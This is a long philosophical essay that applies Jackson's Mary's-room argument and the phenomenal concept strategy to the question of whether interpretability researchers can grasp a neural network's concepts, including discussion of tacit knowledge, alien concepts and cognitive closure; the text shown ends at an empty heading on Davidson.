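A problem for this account is that Mary might also learn to recognise the experience in other people's brain scans, at a glance and without a key, and still not know what red was like. According to Balog, Michael Tye once dealt with such cases by also requiring the concept to have the right functional role, but he thought nobody could specify that role in advance without using phenomenal language. Balog also worries that if a concept of pain is distinct from the pain that triggers it, someone could attend to their own present feeling and judge it to be pain when they felt no pain at all, which seems impossible.

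Balog favours a constitutional account, on which the experience is part of the concept. When someone attends to a pain and thinks about it as such, the pain itself "provides the ink in which the token concept is written". The concept works much like a quotation of the word "dog", which contains the word. Papineau used to hold a version of this view, on which a phenomenal concept has the form "the experience: ___" and an actual or imagined experience fills the blank. Mary in her room has never seen red and can't imagine it, so she can't fill the blank. A sentence about her visual system can't fill it either, for much the same reason that describing a word doesn't quote it. The account also explains why a judgement such as "I am having this experience" seems immune to error.

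Some time after seeing the tomato, Mary might also think, correctly, that she is neither having nor imagining that experience. If every use of a phenomenal concept contained the experience, this thought would always be false. This is one reason Papineau revised his view. He now thinks that phenomenal concepts use sensory templates, which are patterns that the brain stores when it first perceives something and reactivates when it perceives or imagines the thing again.

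The same template can serve different concepts, depending on what kind of information the thinker attaches to it. Someone who has seen a bird might attach the fact that it is missing a claw, and they are then thinking about that particular bird. If they attach the fact that it eats seeds, they may be thinking about the species. If they attach the fact that it goes fuzzy when they are tired, they are thinking about the visual experience. Once Mary has a template for red, she can also keep information about the experience in a separate mental file, and use that file to think about the experience without having or imagining it.

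On this account, a description fails because it doesn't create the template. Humans are born with few sensory templates, if any, and acquire the rest by perceiving things. Papineau stresses that this is a contingent fact about us. If people were born with a template for red, Mary could have known what red was like without leaving her room.

Balog and Papineau now disagree about why the concept refers to the experience. Balog thinks it does so partly because it contains the experience, although she admits that this needs explaining. The concept of an atom also consists of atoms, but that isn't why it refers to them. Papineau thinks the concept refers to the experience because of what the thinker uses it for, and that the presence of the experience is incidental.

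A third group of accounts likens phenomenal concepts to indexicals, words such as "I", "now" and "this" whose reference depends on who uses them and when. John Perry described a shopper who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn sack, until he realises that he is that person. No description of the culprit, however detailed, would have amounted to the thought "it's me". According to Balog, Perry thinks that Mary's new concept is something like "this qualitative character", with the experience guiding what "this" picks out. Her books could describe the experience of seeing red completely, but she couldn't point to it in this way until she had it herself.

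This account has the advantage of relying on a kind of thought that everyone needs anyway. But Papineau objects that "this" refers to different things on different occasions, while Mary's concept refers to the same type of experience whenever she uses it. David Chalmers objects that someone can point inwardly to their present experience and conceive that it has a different character from its actual one. If so, pointing to an experience isn't enough to grasp what it is like. Mary also seems to discover more than her own location among facts she already knew.

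### Whether Mary had the concept all along

Derek Ball, in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (2009), and Tye, who had by then changed his mind, deny that Mary lacked a concept. They follow Burge, who argued that people can have concepts they only partly understand, and claim that Mary could have acquired the concept of seeing red from other people. She has read what they write about it, uses their words and would accept their corrections. When she sees the tomato, she can say that she had always wondered what seeing red was like. This supports their case because she seems to be using the same concept in her old question and her new answer.

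If Ball and Tye are right, no concept requires its owner to have had a particular experience, so physicalists can't explain Mary's ignorance by saying she lacked a concept. According to Sundström, Burge appears to reject this use of his argument.

A common reply, which Torin Alter has defended, is that having a concept is different from mastering it. Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis but hasn't mastered it, since he thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Mary may similarly have borrowed a concept of seeing red that she couldn't master in her room. But the doctor can correct the patient with one sentence, whereas Mary already knows everything that anyone could tell her. So the physicalist can restate the strategy by saying that mastery requires experience, and can use templates, recognition or quotation to explain why. The reply does concede something to Ball and Tye, because having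 a concept, in their sense, requires very little.

One of Papineau's examples suggests that Mary gains a new concept as well. In it, the first coloured thing she sees is a piece of paper, and nobody tells her what colour it is. Later, she thinks that she isn't having that experience now. She can't be using any of the colour concepts she borrowed from other people, because she doesn't know which of them applies. If someone then tells her the paper was red, she learns something, so by Peacocke's test she had two concepts of one experience.

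Ball and Tye could answer that she is only thinking of "the experience I had when I saw the paper", which is an ordinary description. But she might forget the occasion entirely and still remember how the paper looked. This reply seems stronger than the appeal to mastery, because it doesn't depend on how much understanding a person needs to have the concept of red.

### Chalmers's dilemma and other dualist objections

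Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that phenomenal concepts count against physicalism. When Mary thinks about red experience in her new way, they say, she conceives it as it is in itself, and she doesn't conceive it as physical. But anyone who conceives a physical property as it is in itself ought to conceive it as physical. They conclude that the property Mary is thinking about isn't physical.

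Sundström replies that physicalists accept only a weak sense of "as it is in itself". Suppose someone picks up one of several cardboard shapes on sticks, without looking, and says "this shape". They refer to the shape directly, by displaying it, but might have no idea that it has three sides. Mary's concept may likewise pick out a physical property without revealing what that property consists of. Sundström acknowledges that the comparison may be imperfect, because the person holding the cardboard knows almost nothing about its shape, while Mary seems to have a substantial grasp of what red is like.

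Chalmers argues against every version of the strategy at once. Let $P$ be the complete physical truth about the world, and let $C$ be the claim that people have phenomenal concepts, as the physicalist describes them. He asks whether we can coherently conceive of a world in which $P$ is true and $C$ is false.

If we can conceive of all the physical facts being the same without anyone having phenomenal concepts, then those facts don't explain why we have these concepts. The puzzle about how the brain gives rise to experience becomes a puzzle about how it gives rise to phenomenal concepts. If we can't conceive of this, then zombies, imaginary beings who are physically identical to us but have no consciousness, must have phenomenal concepts too. But a zombie Mary who left her room would not learn anything as significant as Mary does, so phenomenal concepts, described in this way, can't explain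 what is special about our knowledge of our own minds.

Papineau accepts both halves of the dilemma. A phenomenal concept involves an experience, and people can think about any experience phenomenally or physically, so they can think about the concept in both ways too. If they think about it phenomenally, there will seem to be a gap between it and the brain, and he explains this gap as he explained the first. If they think about it in terms of its function, a zombie Mary would have such concepts. Like Mary, she would need to leave her room to acquire one, and she would be tempted by dualism. Papineau doesn't mind that his account applies to zombies, since he thinks anything physically identical to a conscious person would be conscious.

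Other physicalists concede more. According to Sundström, Balog agrees that a purely physical account of the concepts doesn't explain our knowledge of experience, but thinks the new gap adds nothing to the original problem. Esa Diaz-Leon argues that physicalists only have to explain why nobody can infer phenomenal descriptions from physical ones.

Whether any of this saves physicalism depends on how much one thinks Mary learns. Chalmers objects that a zombie's discovery would fall well short of Mary's. But even the zombie Mary could not acquire one of her concepts by reading, so his argument does little to weaken the claim that descriptions fail to supply certain concepts.

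### What a complete description leaves out if physicalism is true

If physicalism is true, Mary's books didn't omit any property of the experience of red. But according to the phenomenal concept strategy, she still couldn't get every concept of that experience from them. A person may know everything physical and functional about a state, reason perfectly from it, and still lack a concept of the state, because having the concept depends on the person's own condition, such as having a certain template or being able to recognise the state from within. Understanding a description of that condition doesn't put the person in it.

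Analytic functionalists would reject this conclusion. Jackson, in his later work, would also reject it if it meant that Mary couldn't deduce what red is like. Lewis and Nemirow would say that she lacks abilities, and Ball and Tye would say that she already has the concept. Physicalism alone doesn't decide between these views. If the replies to them succeed, the conclusion stands, though it may be safer to say that the books couldn't give her mastery of the concept.

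It seems possible to acquire the concept without having the experience. Balog describes a case from Daniel Dennett in which a perfect duplicate of Mary comes into existence by chance. Mary has tasted lemon and the duplicate never has, but the duplicate could imagine the taste, compare it with others and recognise it, so she seems to have the concept. Jackson says that false memory traces would be enough. David Hume gives the example of a person who has seen every shade of blue except one, and who could probably imagine the missing shade. So Mary needs a change in herself, and seeing red is only the usual way of producing it. With her knowledge of the brain, she might even design an operation that had the same effect. Her books would then have helped her acquire the concept, but through surgery rather than inference.

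Experience is not always enough, either. Balog points out that people can distinguish millions of shades but form lasting concepts of a few dozen at most. Seeing a shade once may give someone a way to think about it at that moment, but not one they can still use the next day.

The debate concerns concepts of experiences, although Sundström thinks something similar may hold for some perceptual concepts of things around us. Loar's succulent could be an example, if nobody can learn to recognise it by reading. But students learn what an electron or a square root is largely from words and symbols, and Mary's story gives no reason to think they are missing anything. Showing that a description couldn't supply some other concept, such as one a machine uses, would take a separate argument that having the concept depends on being in a condition the description can't produce.

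## Whether an interpreter of AI is in Mary's position

An interpreter who can trace every circuit behind a feature, and still can't see what the hospital's 40 patients have in common, seems to be where Mary was before she left her room. Nobody appears to have developed this comparison into a full argument about AI, but one can reconstruct an argument from claims that various people hold:

1. Interpretability describes a network's representations using physical and functional concepts.
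2. A person can have some concepts only by being in the relevant internal state, or by using that state in their own thinking.
3. Some machine concepts are of this kind.
4. Therefore, interpretability does not give people a grasp of those machine concepts.

The argument also assumes that learning about a state doesn't put the learner in it. This seems safe to assume about people, who can't put their brains into a chosen state just by reading a description of it.

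### Whether interpreters describe only mechanisms

Williams and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability aims to explain how trained networks work by uncovering their mechanisms. Such an explanation covers parts of the network, what causes them to change, and what they cause, so it uses physical and functional concepts.

But interpreters also try to work out what features represent, such as dog heads or curves, and Chalmers wants them to report what a system believes or wants. So the first premise is false as a claim about all interpretability.

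This barely weakens the argument. When an interpreter labels a feature "dog head", she tells readers which of the concepts they already have matches the feature. She can also build a new concept out of old ones, as McCracken and colleagues did with approximate cosets. If no existing concept matches and she can't build one, she has only a number for the feature and a table of what raises and lowers it. The premise is true in such cases, and the argument depends only on them.

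### Concepts that depend on the thinker's own state

The idea that some concepts require being in a particular state comes from the debate about experience. Nagel's claim about bats is one version of it. The book *Knowing What It Is Like* treats it as plausible that people must have fallen in love or eaten Vegemite to know what it is like. Mary's accidental duplicate could imagine the taste of lemon without ever having tasted it, which suggests that the thinker only has to be in the right state, however she got there.

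This weaker requirement could apply to concepts that aren't about experience, such as the desert traveller's concept of an unfamiliar succulent. A description might fail to give someone else that concept because it is too long for a person to use. Or it might be the wrong kind of thing, so that even someone with unlimited time and memory couldn't get the concept from it. Jackson's argument depends on the second kind of failure, since the length of Mary's books is no obstacle to her.

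Real interpreters know far less than Mary. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes an "ordinary Mary" who knows about as much about the brain and colour vision as people normally do. An interpreter is more like her, and may not see what the 40 patients have in common because there are facts she hasn't found yet. In an introduction to the field, Trott describes an "explanatory gap" between knowing a language model's weights and understanding the model. Philosophers use the same phrase for the gap between the brain and experience, but the two gaps may have little in common. Nanda and colleagues closed a gap like Trott's for a model trained on modular addition by analysing its weights. But if Jackson's original argument is right, no amount of analysis would have shown Mary what red is like.

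### Whether any machine concept is like this

The claim that some machine concepts depend on the thinker's own state has the least support. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to it when they say that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to humans. But a concept that isn't obvious can still be easy to explain. Most people wouldn't think of adding two numbers by turning around a circle, but they can follow the procedure once someone describes it.

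Most of the machine concepts researchers have identified are about the outside world. A person can learn what the Golden Gate Bridge is without sharing any of Claude's internal states, just as Mary could learn what a tomato is without having seen red. She lacked a concept of an experience. Such phenomenal concepts are unusual because they are about the thinker's own states. The closest counterpart in a machine would be a concept of its own internal states.

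An unconscious system might still have a recognitional concept that resists definition. Suppose the hospital's feature depends on 20,000 details of a patient's record, $x_1$ to $x_{20000}$, each with its own weight $w_i$, and fires when the total exceeds a threshold $t$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{20000} w_i x_i > t$$

Suppose also that no shorter rule gives the same results. A doctor could then read the whole formula and learn nothing she could use on a ward.

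That obstacle is serious, but it is different from Mary's. An interpreter with Mary's powers of memory and reasoning could work out the sum for any patient at once. She could draw conclusions from it, wonder whether the condition runs in families, and notice that a mistyped laboratory value had set off the feature. It is hard to say what she would be missing. Mary could identify everyone who was seeing red and predict what they would do, but she didn't know what seeing red was like for them. If there is nothing it is like to be the hospital model, the interpreter has nothing of that sort left to learn.

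The interpreter and the model both get their answers about these patients by arithmetic. This counts against the objection that she would still think of the patients differently from the model because it simply recognises them. Her way of sorting them is probably closer to the model's than that of a doctor who knows them by the look of their records.

John Searle's Chinese room raises a harder problem. In this 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. Searle concludes that following the rules doesn't make the man understand Chinese. Similarly, an interpreter who ran the network in her head might get all the right answers without having the concept. The comparison would be fair if she never connected the calculation with anything else she knew. But unlike Searle's man, who has no idea what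 his symbols mean, she knows that one number is a potassium level and another is a risk of illness, and she can use the result in her own thinking.

If the system is unconscious, its concepts don't seem to be out of reach for an ideal interpreter in the way that red was for Mary. They may still be out of reach for actual people, because nobody can take in a formula with 20,000 terms. That limit comes from human memory and attention, but it matters just as much to a human interpreter.

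### Knowing everything a Go program knows

In 2021 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, challenged people to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Programs had already been beating the best professionals at this board game for several years, and the best one available to the public was KataGo. Filan wanted people to understand the current best program, not last year's, so that their understanding would keep pace with progress. Someone who succeeded should be able to say, without running the program, how it would respond to an opponent who copied its moves. They should also be able to write a new program that played just like it, without copying all of the original's numerical parameters.

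Many readers thought the challenge was impossible, or couldn't tell what would count as meeting it. Much of the difficulty came from the word "know". One commenter noted that when a program loses a training game, the only trace of the game may be a slightly different weight. Someone who knew about that change would learn nothing useful about Go unless they ran the program to see its effect. If they then worked out how the program operated, they would gain real knowledge, but the program itself wouldn't have it.

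Richard Ngo compared the challenge to turning an athlete's instincts into a list of propositions. Filan thought the list could include rules for what to do in particular cases. Ngo replied that this was basically asking people to revive an older kind of AI, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand.

Readers also asked whether someone who knew everything the program knew would have to play as well as it does. Filan imagined that they would, though he noted that the program can do more computation than a person can. Paul Christiano described an easier version of the goal, having something that can answer any question about what the program knows. Chess endgame tables are a fairly simple case under this version. They list the result of every position with only a few pieces left, so anyone with the tables can look up whether a position is a win for White, but having them doesn't make a person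 any better at endgames.

Filan asked the sceptics whether they believed that nobody could know everything the program knows without essentially being the program. That belief is close to the view that the program's concepts depend on being in its states, and it reminded one reader of Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" The same reader gave the example of the Go program KataGo. Part of its network might register that White has a ponnuki, a diamond of four stones that strengthens the area around it, and that no nearby black stones cancel its influence. A person can learn that this shape is valuable and what makes it less so. But the network also computes how much the shape is worth in each position, and perhaps no one could match that without doing practically the same calculation.

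The reader tentatively suggested that these exact values are not part of what the program knows. If other programs play equally well with slightly different values, the differences may just be details of how each one works. This seems right. Two professionals can share the concept of a ponnuki while disagreeing a little about what a particular one is worth. If sharing a concept required exact agreement, practically nobody would share one, which is Fodor's problem. So a person needn't become the program to have its concepts. But they do need more than a system that answers their questions, since someone who looks up every answer is no better off than the nurse who runs the model on every record.

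### Mary and the chess engine

A Go program's evaluation of a shape may be hard to put into words, but many concepts in board games have simple definitions. In chess, a pin is an attack on a piece that can't move away without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. The blogger markslight uses this concept in *Mary the Brilliant Computer Scientist*, a new version of Jackson's story. Mary is a computer scientist who has never come across chess but learns every fact about chess engines, including how their transistors carry out the search for a move. When she discovers that people play this game too, she enters and wins a computer chess tournament. The best human players then teach her how they think.

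According to markslight, she learns nothing new from them about how to play. She finds out that English speakers call a pin a "pin" and how people fail to use pins, which will help her teach them. But she must have known about pins already, because engines are superb at exploiting them, and that is a fact about engines. On this view, it doesn't matter if she has to work out each move slowly and with effort.

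This argument is too quick. As markslight admits, someone could work out an engine's moves from the physical events in the computer without knowing about pins, or even that a chess engine was running. That person would understand the machine perfectly in physical terms but have no concept of a pin. Markslight's Mary has the concept because the story includes it among the facts she knows, and the story leaves open whether she could have got it from the other facts.

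One commenter gives a better reason to think she could. All the strategy in chess follows from the rules, so someone with unlimited analytical ability could work out what pins are and why they matter. The commenter argues that analysing a circuit takes the same mental tools as analysing a chess position, but that visualising red takes a different one. If so, a machine concept that consists of drawing conclusions from evidence is like a pin, and an ideal interpreter could reason her way to it. Markslight goes further and claims that Mary could visualise red just by recalling all the facts about it, but one can accept the conclusion about chess without accepting that claim.

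Another commenter observes that Mary might think about pins using pictures of the pieces, words, or something else. Complete knowledge of the engine doesn't determine which she uses. But human players probably differ in this way too, and they don't seem to have different concepts of a pin as a result.

### Tacit knowledge in networks

An engine can also follow a principle that doesn't appear anywhere in its code. Dennett's example was a chess program that tended to bring its queen out early because of how its instructions worked together, although none of them mentioned doing so. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, draws on Dennett to argue that networks may represent things tacitly. An interpreter could then search for a feature that represents a principle and never find one. In a later comment, the essay's author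 asks how a concept feature could understand the concept, if the model is supposed to understand it by activating that feature, and answers that representations get their meaning from what they do.

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies set out conditions for having tacit knowledge of a rule. He wanted something more than behaving as if one followed the rule, but less than storing it in a form that an observer could read off. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies his account to language models. Her example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It has tacit knowledge if it meets three conditions:

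- Its inputs and outputs represent something, as a sentence about the Eiffel Tower does. Davies calls this semantic description.
- One internal mechanism produces all the answers that depend on the same fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris. This is causal systematicity, and a network that had memorised every sentence separately would lack it.
- Inputs of the same type share an internal property that sets off the mechanism. Davies calls this syntactic structure.

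Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations couldn't have syntactic structure. A network's activations for "coffee" are likely to differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern is always present to trigger the mechanism. Budding replies that the patterns needn't be identical as long as they are close together, and language models do place words with similar meanings close together.

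Her evidence for causal systematicity is an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model gave the new answer to rephrased prompts too, and most of its unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to generalise or affected other facts. Other researchers found that editing different parts of the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on the method Meng and colleagues used to locate the fact.

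Even where consciousness plays no part, someone can describe a rule without having it in the way the system does, as tacit knowledge shows. A linguist can state the grammatical rules of a language she can't speak, including rules that children who speak it follow but couldn't state. An interpreter who has found the mechanism behind a model's answers is in a similar position to the linguist.

But the interpreter may lack one of the model's skills rather than a concept. Budding notes that tacit knowledge arguably has no conceptual content, since a speaker can follow a rule of syntax without having the concepts needed to specify it. People also tend to use tacit knowledge only for particular tasks, such as forming sentences, while they can use a belief in many situations. The hospital feature only helps to predict risk, so it looks more like tacit knowledge than like a belief.

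Budding also points out that whether someone can describe a mechanism's meaning depends on their vocabulary. A mechanism that can't be described in everyday words might be describable in technical terms. An interpreter who can't say what a feature represents may therefore need a better vocabulary, which is a more ordinary problem than Mary's.

Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul distinguish two kinds of knowledge that a language model might have. They think language models have instrumental knowledge, which consists of a certain set of abilities. Worldly knowledge is the more ordinary kind that people have, and Yildirim and Paul connect it with structured models of the world. They suggest that language models could recover some worldly knowledge, depending on a trade-off between the value of a world model and the demands of the task.

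Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object that this treats language models as agents rather than as models. A climate model can produce a good forecast without anyone saying it knows about the weather. If they are right, it is doubtful that a language model has any concepts for an interpreter to miss. On Yildirim and Paul's view, a person who wants to share a model's instrumental knowledge has to acquire its abilities, and people rarely acquire abilities just by reading about them.

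### If an AI system has experiences

The argument becomes much stronger if an AI system is conscious. Schubert, in *The Pretty Hard Problem and Robot Consciousness*, concludes that engineers will be able to build machines that interact as capably as people but have no subjective consciousness and, quite plausibly, machines that do have it. A conscious machine that could think about its experiences as they felt to it would have phenomenal concepts. Anyone who thinks Mary's books couldn't give her the concept of seeing red would have to accept that a complete record of the machine's weights and activations couldn't give an interpreter those concepts.

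The interpreter might be even worse off than Mary, who could get what she lacked by looking at a red tomato. If the machine's experiences were like human ones, the interpreter might already have the right concepts and only need to find out which of them applied. If its experiences were unlike any human's, she would be like someone trying to imagine being a bat. Nagel's objective phenomenology might still teach her something about the structure of those experiences, such as which were most alike.

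Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) think people ask too much of explanations of experience. They argue that an explanation normally only has to help its audience grasp the relevant pattern, not relive what it explains. People want more from an explanation of how experience feels, so no explanation can satisfy them. This is a reasonable defence of interpretability as a way of explaining a system. But an interpreter could have a good explanation of the machine's experiences and still lack its concepts of them, which is all the argument about Mary concludes. People are often in the same position with one another. Goedecke, who defends using everyday psychology to understand AI, notes that we can also doubt whether the concepts we find in other people are real, and that few people think we should stop interpreting each other.

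If a machine reacted as Mary did, it would be hard to tell from that whether it was conscious. *mAIry's room* imagines an artificial version of Mary and argues that such agents can treat certain inputs as something other than mere information. For example, an agent that learns from rewards might know everything about its reward channel before receiving any reward, and the first reward could still change the agent in a way that the knowledge hadn't. The essay claims only a loose analogy with human experience. *Seeing Red* proposes to model a simple mind that would react as Mary does, and for a genuine reason, to find out where the reaction comes from. If quite simple systems can react like this, an AI system's insistence that nobody could understand one of its states from the outside would be weak evidence that the state was an experience.

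### What practice can supply

People may be able to learn through practice what a description leaves out. Lewis and Nemirow held that Mary gained only abilities when she left her room, and people usually gain abilities by doing things. The doctor in the hospital example learned to pick out the model's patients by studying records, without a formula. Researchers have trained chess grandmasters on concepts taken from the program AlphaZero. One of Filan's readers thought the real question was whether a Go program's knowledge could fit into something like a one-year training course for professionals.

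Practice can help with a concept whose definition is too long, because people don't need to understand the abilities they use. Someone who recognises a friend's face combines many details without knowing what they are or how much each one counts. With enough examples and corrections, a doctor might learn to recognise some of what the 20,000-term formula picks out. But people can't perceive every pattern, so this wouldn't work for every formula. She might also learn a slightly different concept that disagreed with the model's only in rare cases, and she and anyone testing her might not find out.

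Practice with the model's predictions alone wouldn't replace interpretability, because each prediction is a single risk score that mixes the effects of many features. The interpreter found the distinct group of 40 patients by looking inside the network. She can also choose better examples for the doctor. She might edit a record until the feature stops firing and show the doctor both versions, or check that the doctor isn't relying on something that merely accompanies the condition, such as a billing code. Another of Filan's readers suggested something similar for Go, which was to show people the training games that taught the program to play better than professionals.

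Interpretability is therefore still useful for preparing lessons and marking them, but the doctor grasps the concept through practice. This is a concession for anyone who hoped that a good enough explanation would give people a machine's concepts. Practice also doesn't provide what people usually want from interpretability, which is an explanation of the model's decisions. A doctor who would have flagged the same patient but can't say why is little help to someone asking why the model did. The hospital would then have two judges whose decisions nobody could explain, although the doctor could at least investigate what was wrong with the flagged patients.

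## Whether an AI could have concepts that no human can acquire

Practice helps a doctor only with concepts that humans can learn. People might be unable to learn some machine concepts, however long they trained and however good the explanations were. If a system relied heavily on such concepts, interpreters could describe its mechanism completely and still be unable to use those concepts in their own thinking.

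### Concepts people lack and concepts people cannot have

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the problem in terms of sets. Let $C_M$ be the concepts that a machine understands and $C_H$ the concepts that its human interpreter understands. If every machine concept is also a human one, so that $C_M \subset C_H$, the interpreter can immediately understand all the concepts the machine uses. Otherwise there is a remainder, $C_M \setminus C_H$, of concepts that the machine has and the human lacks. The alien concepts $C_A$ are a part of that remainder:

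$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H$$

They matter to the machine's computation, and no amount of effort, translation or explanation would bring them within human reach.

The remainder could be large and still contain no alien concepts. Nobody had the concept of an electron in 1700, but people later acquired it. The approximate coset was in the remainder until McCracken and colleagues constructed it from group theory. A single successful explanation shows that a concept was never alien. However many explanations fail, the next one might work, so anyone who claims that a concept is alien needs an argument about human limits as well as a record of failed attempts to explain it.

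The answer also depends on what help people may use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow them plenty of time, good explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. This seems fair, since mathematicians can understand a proof even if they need paper to follow it. But there has to be some limit, because if the tools included a computer that ran the model, the nurse who checks whether the feature fires would count as understanding it.

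Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful view explanatory optimism. According to the strong principle, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence whose knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class"; according to the weak one, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak principle is true. They offer both as conjectures, say they give no arguments for them, and ask other researchers to make them precise and prove or refute them.

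The principles are hard to test at present because nobody has said what an explanatory complexity class is, or which systems are in the same one as people. Until someone does, an optimist could respond to any failure by putting the system in a higher class. The word "most" is also a problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring it by how much of the variation in a network's behaviour people can explain, but the unexplained part could contain the one concept that decides which patients get treatment. The principles also concern what a network has learned in a general form, whereas answers it has memorised may affect its behaviour without containing anything to understand.

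### Simulating a network and understanding it

Following the physicist David Deutsch, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare their principle to a result about computers. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can simulate any other when given the right instructions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would like a similar theory of explanation, in which some intelligences could understand any other in the same class. If people were universal in this way, no machine in the same class could have a concept that people cannot acquire.

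People are universal in the computational sense, meaning that a person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation a computer can. This includes running a language model by hand. For a model with 8 billion weights, which needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, a person doing one operation per second would take about 500 years to produce a single word fragment. They would then have the model's output but would not know why the model produced that fragment rather than another.

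More speed wouldn't help her much, because she would still lack the short description that Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say understanding requires. The universality of computers guarantees that one machine can follow another's steps, but those steps may have no short description, or none that a person could find and use. The comparison therefore shows what kind of theorem would support explanatory optimism, but gives little reason to think the theorem is true.

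People can learn a difficult idea by breaking it into parts, naming each part and then thinking with the names, as engineers do with the transistors, gates and adders of a processor. People have learned most of what they know about complicated things this way, and it probably makes many machine concepts learnable. But it works only if the idea has parts that make sense separately. The 20,000-term formula for the hospital's feature may not have such parts, since it's possible that each term contributes a little and no group of terms means anything by itself.

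### McGinn on cognitive closure

One reason to expect limits on the concepts humans can acquire is that other animals have such limits. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called this kind of limit cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, presumably can't grasp what an electron is, even though electrons are real. McGinn sees no guarantee that human minds, which are also products of biology, can grasp every property.

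McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as David Hume believed human minds did. Such a mind could never have the concept of an atom, so if it noticed the things that atoms explain, it would be permanently puzzled by them. An interpreter could likewise have good evidence that something unites the hospital's 40 patients but be unable to form the concept of what it is.

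Much of McGinn's argument concerns what introspection can reveal about how the brain produces consciousness, and that part doesn't carry over to machine concepts. The general point about minds does, but the examples support it unevenly. McGinn compares people thinking about consciousness to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but some five-year-olds later become physicists. John Locke thought we would never have a true science of matter, and McGinn accepts that Locke now looks wrong. People got past the limits of their senses with theories, mathematics and instruments, none of which monkeys have. The monkey example therefore shows that a mind can be closed to something real, but it is weaker evidence about minds that can extend themselves in these ways.

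In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) object that McGinn confuses two kinds of closure. People are representationally closed to a property if they can never produce a true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively. Quantum superposition, on which a particle can be in two places at once, may be a case of psychological closure without representational closure. Physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe accurately how particles behave, even if nobody ever finds the theory intuitive. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that psychological closure is no obstacle to scientific knowledge.

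With AI, people start with an exact description and hope to grasp what it describes. The 20,000-term formula is a complete and true account of when the hospital's feature fires, so nobody who has it is representationally closed to the feature. But a doctor with the formula lacks the abilities that physicists have with superposition. Physicists can apply superposition to new experiments, draw conclusions from it, combine it with other ideas and recognise when someone has misapplied it. They have most of the marks of grasp and lack only the feeling that it makes sense. Finding a machine concept bizarre is therefore poor evidence that it is alien, since people might learn to use it anyway.

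### What an alien concept might be like

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, social media and traffic data, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a disease that nobody had noticed, and then people would only have to name it. Or it might fit none of their categories of cause, such as disease or violence, and they would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

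Cappelen and Dever call this alien content, but they use "alien" for any content that people don't already have. They suggest that people might eventually learn the new category from examples. If so, the category would be in the remainder $C_M \setminus C_H$ but would not be alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. The same is true of the hospital's feature if a doctor can learn to recognise the patients.

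In a stranger example, an AI system that makes maps is free to redesign its methods. It adopts projections that people find less and less natural, uses an unfamiliar geometry, and represents relations of space, time and politics in a single scheme. People looking for the cause of the early deaths at least knew that the system was sorting things into a category, but people looking at these maps might not know what any symbol was supposed to do. Cappelen and Dever think that the maps could become wholly incomprehensible. They add that output can look familiar without having familiar content. For example, a language model's English sentences, if they mean anything, might express constraints on probabilities instead of claims that are true or false.

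These examples are meant to make alien content seem possible, and they do that fairly well. They don't show how likely it is, because Cappelen and Dever stipulate that people can't make sense of the system. They don't think alien content would rule out communication, since people might find similar contents of their own or adopt the system's.

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund argues that these cases differ in kind. A word for the factor behind the early deaths would resemble "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before then. Such a word may be too odd for people to learn in practice, but it is still an ordinary predicate, a word that applies to some things and not to others. Eklund therefore doesn't count a language as alien merely for containing it. He reserves the term for languages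 with a different structure. Their sentences might be made of something other than names and predicates, or they might have no sentences that could be true or false.

However, a language with a strange structure can be easy to learn. In one of Eklund's examples, a language contains the sentence "Socrates Plato", which isn't a sentence in English. If its speakers put two names together to say that the two are identical, anyone can quickly learn to read it. Eklund therefore asks whether the symbols of a supposed alien language represent anything, and whether its strangeness is more than superficial. He believes that truly alien languages are possible, mostly because he has found no convincing reason why they shouldn't be.

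The predicates that Eklund sets aside are probably a bigger problem for an interpreter. The hospital's feature has a familiar structure, since it applies to some patients and not to others, but a rule with 20,000 terms may be impossible for a person to learn.

Eklund gives a reason to think AI systems might develop unfamiliar structures. If the linguist Noam Chomsky is right, people acquire language with the help of innate structures specific to it, whereas deep learning relies on general methods. There would then be no particular reason to expect a language that an AI system developed for itself to resemble human ones. Eklund stresses that this is speculative. He also sees no reason why a system without those innate structures couldn't learn a human language, including its actual structure.

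### Davidson's argument against untranslatable concepts

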